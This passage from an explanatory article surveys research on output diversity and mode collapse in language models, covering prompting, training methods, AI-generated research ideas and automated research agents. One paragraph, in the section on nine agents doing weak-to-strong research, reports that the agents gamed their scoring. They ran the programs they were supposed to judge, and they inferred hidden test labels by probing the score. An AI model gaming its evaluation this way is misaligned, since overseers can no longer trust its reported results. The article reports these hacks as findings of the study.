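| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Chance, with the same model and prompt | 11% | 34% |

Prompts raised originality when they cast the model as a highly creative person, told it to think across different fields, or told it to avoid generic ideas. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving an example didn't help significantly. The right prompt also depended on the model. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models with the creative persona but as low as eleventh with other prompts. Forbidding titles and colons pushed models towards identical phrasings and reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points.

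These percentages are specific to this set of prompts and models. Four of the ten prompts were trivial variations, such as one with spelling mistakes, and replacing them with stronger prompts could have increased the prompt's share. The 11% for chance also understates how much single ideas vary, because averaging the ideas in a response cancels out much of the variation. Responses contained from about 14 to more than 150 ideas on average, depending on the model. The percentages also describe variation in originality, which is different from diversity.

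Outputs from the same prompt vary enough by chance that trying two prompts once each can't reliably show which is better. Haase and colleagues recommend at least 50 samples to capture the full range of a model's answers.

### Whether prompting can undo a loss in training

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the collapse they measured lies in the model's weights and that changes at inference alone can't fix it. Their evidence is that the Olmo 3 Think models mostly stayed repetitive with reasoning switched off, but this tests only one possible cause. The experiment didn't test lists, assigned directions or any other way of asking the model for something different.

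The weights determine a distribution for every possible prompt, so the distribution can collapse for one prompt without collapsing for all of them. The Tülu result is direct evidence against the broad claim, because Verbalized Sampling nearly tripled the diversity of a post-trained model's poems without changing its weights. But a third of the base model's diversity was still missing, and we can't tell from embedding distance whether the recovered part consisted of the base model's ideas. A prompt also can't recover an answer that training has made almost impossible to reach. Running the same prompts on the Olmo 3 checkpoints and counting the ideas in the outputs would settle much of the disagreement.

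### A worked comparison

Suppose a school wants ideas for reducing food waste in its canteen. Someone sends the ordinary prompt 50 times, each time in a new conversation with the same model and settings. They then repeat the test with one change, assigning ten answers to each of five directions: menus, serving, storage, pupils' habits and prices. If they also changed the temperature, they couldn't tell which change had made the difference.

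The 100 answers then go into one shuffled list, so that the people judging them don't know which prompt produced which answer. They first mark each answer as usable or not, then group the usable ones by idea. The results might look like this:

| | Ordinary prompt | Five directions |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 48 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Different usable ideas | 6 | 14 |
| Share of the most common idea | 58% | 20% |
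| Inverse Simpson number | 2.4 | 8.9 |

More of the answers are unusable with the directions, but the school gets more than twice as many usable ideas. If the version with directions uses 1.6 times as many tokens, a fair test of cost would also give the ordinary prompt 80 attempts. If the 30 extra attempts yield only one or two more usable ideas, the directions are worth the money. If the staff's reading time is scarcer than money, the relevant comparison is at 50 answers each.

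A single task can't show that the method works in general, so anyone who plans to rely on it should repeat the comparison on several others. Rerunning the new prompt on another day and looking at its most common answers can also show whether the method has replaced one overused answer with another.

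## Training models to keep their variety

Developers can also try to prevent a model from losing variety. Standard preference optimization and reinforcement learning don't reward variety, so researchers have tried changing the preference data, the reward, the text a model sees before it answers, and the model's weights.

### Choosing rare answers as winners

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, usually the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, kept the algorithm but picked different pairs. Their method, DivPO, samples many answers to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and groups the best into a top band and the worst into a bottom band. The winner is the rarest answer in the top band, and the loser is the most common answer in the bottom band. If scores run from 0 to 10 and each band covers 30% of the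 range, any answer that scores above 7 can win. With bands of zero width, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Rarity can be measured by the answer's probability under the model, by how few of the other answers use its words, or by asking another language model.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Averaged over the three attributes, distinct values made up 8.5% of the valid outputs after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after DivPO, while the quality score hardly changed. The abstract describes this as 45.6% more diverse, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the share rose more than sixfold.

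This was an easy test because training and evaluation used the same prompt. The most successful version also chose its winners by word frequency, which is close to what the evaluation counted.

In a second test, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower for quality. The abstract describes this as an increase in story diversity, although the figure is for the word lists. The gain in the stories was much smaller. When the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's and scored about 2% lower.

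### Rewarding answers for being different

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put the incentive in the reward. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer then earns

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

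Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the word "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its share is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so each has a share of 1. If the bug jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7 and 0.1, multiplying quality by share gives rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so the 0.7 joke gains the most, and the 0.1 joke becomes less likely even though it is unique.

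Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 user requests and compared DARLING with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which used only the quality reward. The table shows the number of distinct answers on *NoveltyBench* and how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

| | 8B: distinct answers | 8B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate |
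|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 32% | 2.95 | 45% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 49% | 2.31 | 73% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55% | 4.26 | 80% |

The counts of distinct answers aren't an independent check, because DARLING's classifier and the one in *NoveltyBench* were trained on the same human labels. The results on competition mathematics are stronger evidence, since a program checks the answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained with DARLING solved 61% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 53% when trained with the quality reward alone. It also solved more problems on the first attempt, 27% compared with 23%.

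Li and colleagues also tried a cruder measure of difference, which worked less well. They rewarded four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. The 8B model's wording was almost as varied as DARLING's, but its count of distinct answers was only 3.59. On mathematics problems, the model often earned this reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

DARLING has side effects too. In one example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. The trained model named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it added several lines of product details to every answer. Li and colleagues count the different reasons for the two Bellroy answers as variety, though the second answer would not help a user who wanted another shop.

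### Training numbered roles

A model trained with DivPO or DARLING becomes more varied on every prompt, including those where the user wants one dependable answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes MoDA, which makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with an instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". Nobody defines the roles. The model learns to answer differently under each number because the reward favours answers that are far apart:

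reward = quality + (distance to the most similar answer, if quality is high enough) − penalties

The quality threshold comes from the scores of five answers the original model gave to the same prompt. Each answer's diversity is measured against only the most similar answer, so two identical answers score zero for diversity, however different they are from the other four. The penalties discourage excessive length, odd formatting and switching languages. Users include the role numbers only when they want a set of answers rather than one.

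The paper also retrained its rivals on the same model, Qwen3 8B with reasoning switched off. These are the mean embedding distances for open-ended user requests and for two scientific tasks, with quality scores for the latter:

| | User requests: distance | Hypotheses: distance | Hypotheses: quality | Paper proposals: distance | Paper proposals: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.13 | 0.14 | 4.03 | 0.16 | 4.25 |
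| DARLING, its own recipe | 0.19 | 0.21 | 3.73 | 0.19 | 4.03 |
| DARLING, MoDA's data | 0.20 | 0.22 | 3.44 | 0.54 | 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 0.20 | 3.89 | 0.23 | 3.96 |
| MoDA | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3.80 | 0.18 | 3.96 |

MoDA greatly increased the variety of hypotheses and slightly lowered their quality, but it hardly changed the paper proposals. The comparison is biased towards MoDA, because every model received the role numbers but only MoDA had trained with them. Training still added variety beyond the effect of the prompt, since MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's with the same role numbers.

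MoDA's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. More than 80% of that gain came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model did badly with reasoning off, so the model may simply have become better at answering in the expected format.

The results look worse with reasoning on. The distance for user requests reached 0.91, about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because they used different data, but it suggests that some of MoDA's answers may have drifted off topic. On *NoveltyBench*, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

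An earlier workshop abstract for *Forty Shades of Blue* reported a 29.1% gain in embedding diversity, while the September 2026 paper reports 265% on user requests. The two versions used different sets of benchmarks, so neither figure is a good prediction of the gain on a new task.

### Keeping the topics learned in pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) separates what a response is about from how well it is written. In its method, annotation-anchored training, a language model first adds short tags to the pretraining documents, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad" or "TOPIC: family relationships", and a new model learns to write both the tags and the text. During supervised fine-tuning, the new model is given tags for each example response but is barely trained to predict them, so it still chooses topics much as it learned to from the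 web. When someone asks for a story, the model writes a set of tags and then a story to match.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters. They asked the models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured the entropy of eight features, including location, genre and the main character's name. For the largest model, standard fine-tuning lowered the average entropy from 8.56 to 6.88, while the anchored model scored 8.30, closing about 85% of the gap. At the smaller sizes, the method closed 73% and 56% of the gap. Accuracy on standard benchmarks stayed within about 1.5 points of standard fine-tuning.

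The full method has to start in pretraining, so most developers can't use it because they start from an existing model. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for standard fine-tuning. It is also unclear how well the method would work on models as large as commercial ones. Springer and colleagues did find that the problem grows with size. Across the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones.

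### Editing the weights directly

*CreativityNeuro* describes a method that needs no training or example answers. It runs a model on creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and on ordinary ones, such as "Be precise". For each set of prompts, it scores every weight by multiplying the weight's absolute value by the strength of the signal passing through it, summing over all tokens. It then selects the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the ordinary ones, and increases them by a fixed proportion.

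The paper tested six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the Divergent Association Task, the ten most common words in each model's output fell from 25.5% of that output to about 15%. The researchers used the same task to pick the best settings for each model, so the result probably overstates the improvement somewhat.

The human ratings are more convincing. In total, 720 people rated answers to the Alternate Uses Task and ideas for game show challenges, with some people evaluating this method and others a rival one. The edit raised originality by 0.36 standard deviations on the first task and 0.40 on the second, but people found the suggested uses less useful. Answers from the same model also remained nearly as similar to one another, with embedding similarity falling by only 2.4% and 5.5%.

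Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about 3 points. Leaving out weights that were important for MMLU questions didn't help, and accuracy fell slightly further.

### Models that are too varied

All of these methods aim to make a model more varied, but some models are already more varied than the people they should imitate. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with a ratio:

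R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

If R is 2, the model has half as many effective answers as people do. If R is below 1, the model is too varied, or *over-dispersed*.

An imperfect model can be more or less repetitive than people. If people split evenly between two answers, two people's answers match 50% of the time, and any uneven split makes the model more repetitive. With a 60–40 split, for example, two of the model's answers match 52% of the time. But if people split 90–10, their answers match 82% of the time, while those of a model that splits 80–20 match only 68% of the time.

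The study used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three opinion surveys, three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. The Qwen model that started closest to that level rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

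On programming problems, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four towards 1. The human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong answers.

The paper also proves that a model can't fit its target closely and still have the wrong amount of variety:

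|chance of a match for the model − chance for people| ≤ √KL(people, model)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the KL divergence on the right. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the two chances of a match differ by at most 0.1. For a question on which people have four effective answers, the model would then have between about three and seven. Similar chances of a match don't imply a small divergence, because a model that picks the wrong option 90% of the time has the same chance of a match as people who pick the right one 90% of the time.

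These results show that fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the variety of a model's output towards that of its examples, so the output becomes narrow when the examples are narrow. Springer and colleagues confirmed this by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 short stories limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. With standard fine-tuning, the range of topics in the output followed the range in the data. The range in the data affected anchored models much less, which helps when the examples are too narrow but is a drawback when the model should match them.

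The same reasoning doesn't cover preference optimization, because collecting more judgments won't restore variety if raters favour familiar answers.

### Patterns that standard metrics miss

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that methods meant to preserve diversity have been judged by superficial measures. It examines how emotions rise and fall over a story and how the story opens. Models trained with these methods still lacked variety in both. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference signal implicitly favours certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies.

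The explanation is plausible because most of these methods still reward quality as scored by a preference model. If that model gives tender endings high scores, a reward for embedding distance can produce stories about a lighthouse, a bakery and a space station that all end tenderly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes penalties for faults of this kind in creative writing, including continuing a story past its natural ending with paragraphs of sentimental reflection and inventing a whole society as an allegory for one emotional lesson.

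MoDA's metrics would miss a pattern in its own examples. When asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA named six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

The objection matters less when people want surface differences. Someone who asks for shades of blue needs different names, and MoDA gave 40 different names in 100 answers, while the original model gave 18. DARLING's results in mathematics don't depend on a text metric. For fiction, though, *Narrative Flattening* makes the related point that embedding distances don't specify which properties of a story are worth keeping. Human stories also share emotional patterns, so tests of emotional arcs need a human baseline, just as tests of metaphors do.

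### Choosing a method and checking it

A developer should first check whether the model is too uniform or too varied for the task. If several thousand human answers are available, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them is the simplest remedy. DivPO is a small change for a team that already uses DPO, because it affects only how preference pairs are chosen. DARLING suits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and MoDA suits a product that sometimes needs one answer and sometimes a set.

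People who download open weights can use any method that starts from a finished model, if they have the hardware. If the base model is also available, they could try the recipe in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026). It collects answers from the base model, has the instruction-tuned model rewrite them, removes those that are unsafe or ignore the instructions, and uses the rest in DPO. CreativityNeuro takes less compute but reduces accuracy, so it suits brainstorming better than a general assistant.

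An evaluation of any of these methods needs prompts that weren't in training and at least one measure that wasn't part of the reward. It should also compare the trained model with the original model given the best available prompt, since training is only worthwhile if it does better than that. Quality scores should come from the varied answers themselves. MoDA's benchmark accuracy, for example, doesn't measure whether its six answers to a user's request were any good.

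A developer who trains a model to write stories that are far apart in embedding space could check whether the plots also vary. The developer would collect 50 stories each from the original model, the trained model and human writers, all for the same prompts, and have readers who don't know the source label each story's opening, emotional arc and ending. If the trained model's stories have many more settings but 45 of the 50 still end in a reconciliation, compared with 15 of the human stories, the training has improved the metric but barely changed the plots.

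## Using models to generate research ideas

Someone who uses a model to find research ideas needs the ideas to be new and at least one of them to hold up when tested. An expert can rate a proposal in half an hour, but carrying it out may take months, so most studies collect only ratings. These ratings are poor predictors of how a project will go.

### Ideas that experts rated as more novel

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of research ideas from a language model and from experts, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, on topics such as bias, coding or factual accuracy. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the model's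 were right only half the time.

Seventy-nine researchers rated the proposals on scales from 1 to 10. The model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

The human ideas probably weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. To select the model's ideas, the program generated 4,000 for each topic, removed near-duplicates, ranked the rest by having the model repeatedly choose between two proposals, and took the top-ranked ones.

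Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic remained after duplicates were removed, even though every prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and included an instruction to avoid them. The high novelty scores therefore apply only to a few proposals selected from a highly repetitive pool.

The figure of 200 is rough. The program discarded an idea if its embedding similarity to any earlier idea on the topic exceeded 0.8, so each new idea had to pass more comparisons than the last. Suppose two different ideas have a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.8. After 1,000 ideas, the next one has a 63% chance of being discarded even if it is new. This rule may explain some of the apparent exhaustion, but it is hard to say how much without thousands of human ideas for comparison.

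The reviewers also disagreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group put in the top or bottom quarter, the groups agreed 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The rankings from the model that ranked the ideas matched the reviewers' judgments 53% of the time.

### What happened when people carried the ideas out

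In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the first study to researchers to carry out. Forty-three researchers finished, 24 with a model's idea and 19 with a person's. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. They spent an average of about 100 hours on the project, and each wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing whether the idea came from a model or a person.

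| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | Model ideas: proposal | Model ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model ideas' scores fell by one to two points on all four measures, significantly more than the human ideas' scores did. The model ideas ended up with lower scores than the human ideas on every measure, but none of these differences is statistically significant when each project's scores are averaged into one. The models' early advantage disappeared, but the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

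Luck probably exaggerates the fall. The 24 model ideas first averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of model ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. If some of the extra half point came from luck with reviewers, it would have disappeared in any second round of reviews. But even a fall from 5.5 to 4.1 would be much larger than the change in the human ideas' scores.

Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. The model ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals even tended to be less exciting as finished projects, though 24 ideas are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Both studies used a 2024 model, and newer models may well propose better experiments. The weak correlation is a problem for anyone who picks projects by rating proposals, whichever model wrote them.

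### Combining approaches and changing one part

A reviewer who scores a single proposal can't tell whether its source keeps making the same kind of suggestion. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this repetition by comparing ideas that started from the same literature. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and had a language model identify each paper's main idea and four to eight earlier works that probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works.

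GPT-5.4-mini sorted every idea by the gap that motivated it and the kind of method it proposed, using seven categories for each. The effective numbers below are calculated from the entropies Chen and colleagues published.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a need to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method mainly combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
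| Effective number of motivations, out of 7 | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Effective number of methods, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

For two of the models, Chen and colleagues also reduced each idea to one sentence and recorded its main verb. "Integrate" or a close equivalent appeared in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People more often replaced a component (9% versus 1% for the models) or separated two things that earlier methods treated together (2.3% versus 0.2%). Given several papers on summarising long documents, for example, a model might propose a framework that unifies their methods, while a person might replace a component that fails on documents over a certain length.

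Poor writing or vagueness doesn't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals were slightly more specific than the human ones and contained less boilerplate, but they still relied heavily on connecting and combining. Giving models more information or having them reason didn't help either. Two models moved further from the human pattern when they first read and summarised the full papers. With reasoning switched on, the share of Qwen3 8B's ideas that aimed to connect separate work rose from 50% to 71%.

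The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human ideas had survived experiments, revision and peer review. People's first ideas may include more combinations than their published papers do. The prompt also included an instruction to look for gaps across the supplied papers, which encourages proposals that link them. Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other wordings, so the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation. A closer comparison would use ideas that researchers come up with on the spot from the same abstracts.

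### Good product ideas from a narrower range

Ideas from a narrow range can still be good. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas for products that college students might buy for $50 or less. MBA students wrote 200 of the ideas for a course in 2021, before chatbots were common. GPT-4 wrote another 200, half of them after being given six ideas that had done well in earlier courses. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

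The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for ideas GPT-4 wrote without seeing examples and 49% for those it wrote after seeing them. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. More persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain its higher ratings, because ratings hardly changed when a model rewrote the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. Other raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel, scoring them about 36% on a scale from 0 to 100%, compared with 41% for the students' ideas.

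GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students' ideas. Their average embedding similarity was 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students', and most of that gap remained after a model reworded all 400 ideas in one style. Fifty people wrote the student ideas, so this is a comparison between one model and a group, but a company choosing between the two would face the same comparison.

On average, the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy the product. The ideas GPT-4 didn't generate may therefore not have had much commercial value, but a company looking for one exceptional product might still find it among them.

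Terwiesch and colleagues also tried to make the ideas more varied, mostly with GPT-4o:

| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity (1 − average similarity) |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Ideas pooled from four developers' models | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary lists | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, after making each idea "bolder" twice | 0.58 |
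| GPT-4o, one idea per conversation | 0.45 |

The personas described possible customers, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt raised diversity by less than 0.01, so a starting point probably has to relate to the task to help. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o kept making the same changes, such as adding a scent. Terwiesch and colleagues reported no purchase ratings for these more varied sets, so it isn't clear how much the added variety reduced quality.

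Generating more ideas is another way to cover more of the possible ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the closest idea in GPT-4o's pool. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. If another tenfold increase brought the same reduction, the average would be about 0.41 with 10,000 ideas. The distance for the student idea that was hardest to match fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

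The distance to the closest match can't increase as a pool grows, so its decline alone doesn't show that GPT-4o was reaching human ideas efficiently. The paper describes coverage as approaching the human level, but its main text doesn't give the distances between two groups of student ideas that a reader would need to check that claim.

### Searching where researchers are unlikely to look

*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate program to choose what to combine, and the language model only writes the proposal. The program looks for directions that make sense given the literature but that few researchers are likely to think of. It works in three steps.

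A language model breaks 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, and an algorithm groups these into 273 recurring building blocks, called *idea atoms*. The average paper contains about three atoms. A small network then learns which atoms tend to occur together. Its *coherence* score for a set of atoms is the average log-probability of each atom given the ones before it.

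Third, another network learns which atoms the same researcher is likely to use. During training, it is given some of an author's atoms and must pick out the rest from a set that includes other authors' atoms. To score a new combination, it finds the closest matches among 39,791 authors and takes their median similarity as the combination's *availability*. The median prevents a single author who publishes on many topics from giving an unusual combination a high score.

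After standardising both measures, the program ranks each combination by

score = (1 − β) × coherence − β × availability

If β, the weight on low availability, is 0.7, then coherence has a weight of 0.3. A combination one standard deviation above average for coherence and two below average for availability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A more conventional combination, two standard deviations above average for coherence but only half of one below for availability, scores 0.95. Artiles and colleagues scored all 3.35 million sets of three atoms this way, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned the top 300 into proposals.

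The 300 combinations had a Vendi Score of 225, meaning they were as diverse as 225 completely different ones. When Claude Opus 4.7 chose the atoms itself, the score was 57 with separate calls and 198 when it chose all 300 in one conversation. Random choice scored highest, at 250, so a high score means little without a check on quality.

Ten people with postgraduate training each rated one proposal from each source. The method's proposals and Claude's both averaged 4.03 overall, random combinations averaged 3.75, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 3.68. With ten ratings per source, these differences are very uncertain. Random combinations also scored well enough to suggest that a good writer can make almost any three techniques sound like a plausible project.

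A stronger test used only papers published before 2025 to predict the combinations that appeared in 2025. The program ranked 1.14 million sets of three atoms, and Artiles and colleagues checked the top 10,000. Ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations in the 2025 papers, 36 times as many as expected by chance. But most of those 762 had occurred in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 combinations that were new in 2025, the list contained 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised the number of new combinations found to 40.

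Higher settings did less well. At 0.6, the list contained only 16 of the new combinations, close to the number expected by chance. Artiles and colleagues generated their proposals at 0.7, so the prediction test offers little support for that setting. This doesn't show that the proposals are bad, since ideas that few researchers would think of shouldn't appear in many papers a year later. Two members of the team co-founded the company that funded the work, and the company sells tools for finding research directions.

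After ideas were chosen, an automated system developed ten from each method by running small experiments and writing reports. Two of Claude's ten initial ideas were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but eight of its ten final reports were. None of the ideas from the new method drifted toward interpretability. A varied set of ideas can evidently become uniform again while agents work on them.

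### Nine agents working on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tracked this kind of convergence over several days of research. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the AI safety problem of training a capable model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

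The problem suits automation because a program can score every attempt. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 65% has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.25. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23.

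Wen and colleagues then set up nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents chose their own ideas, ran experiments, submitted predictions for scoring, and shared findings and code. In one version, each agent received a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. In the other, all nine started without directions.

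To measure variety, Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, Wen and colleagues calculated the entropy of the families the agents were working on. Nine agents in nine families would give 3.17 bits. Six agents in self-training and one in each of three other families would give 1.45 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally common families.

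Without directions, the agents quickly concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, and the entropy fell. With directions, they kept exploring different families of approaches, improved faster and finished with a better result. After five days and 800 combined agent-hours, the directed team reached a PGR of 0.97 for about $18,000. The undirected team still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR of 0.23, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

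The results compare only two teams. Because the agents shared their findings, they weren't nine independent trials, and a repeat could turn out differently. The directions may also have helped by containing good hints, whether or not they increased variety. A researcher could separate these effects by running several teams and giving all nine agents on some teams the same useful direction.

In the team's earlier trials, detailed plans worked less well than a vague direction, which left agents free to change course. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and agents wasted time on ideas that sounded sensible but didn't work. A fixed sequence of steps also made things worse, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had given an idea a quick, small-scale test.

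The agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On coding tasks, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off the answers. Some worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these particular hacks, and they disqualified the ones they detected. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so even legitimate methods had many chances to fit the test set.

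Results on other datasets therefore better show what the agents discovered. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the best human-tuned result. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post lists it as one of the top performers, with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences, but on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. One failed test of a lower-scoring method can't show how well the agents' ideas transfer in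 general, but nothing yet shows that a high score on small models carries over to large ones.

### New mathematics and reliable checkers

Models can nonetheless produce ideas that surprise specialists. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The result implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast method can do it. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

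In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) described the counterexample as innovative because it drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks. A separate Quanta Magazine article describes an AI's discovery of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said couldn't exist. A judge that trusted the literature would have rejected the idea that the object exists, but a formal proof now supports it.

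The unit-distance result connects distant fields, something Chen and colleagues found that models do too often. Most such connections produce nothing useful, but in mathematics a model can try many and keep the ones that a checker confirms.

A model with repetitive outputs can still find something new if it makes enough attempts. Suppose an unusual approach appears in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and succeeds in a tenth of those. Each attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and 30,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A user who sees only ten outputs would probably not see the approach at all. Agents can also learn from failed attempts, which may shorten the search considerably. But if training has made it practically impossible for the model to produce an approach, no realistic number of attempts will find it.

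The checker has to be very reliable. In the same example, 30,000 attempts would contain about three correct solutions. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of the failures would also accept about 300 bad ones, and someone would have to sort through them all. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about earlier systems. FunSearch and AlphaTensor made real advances because a program tested every candidate, whereas GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when evaluating the chemistry agent ChemCrow.

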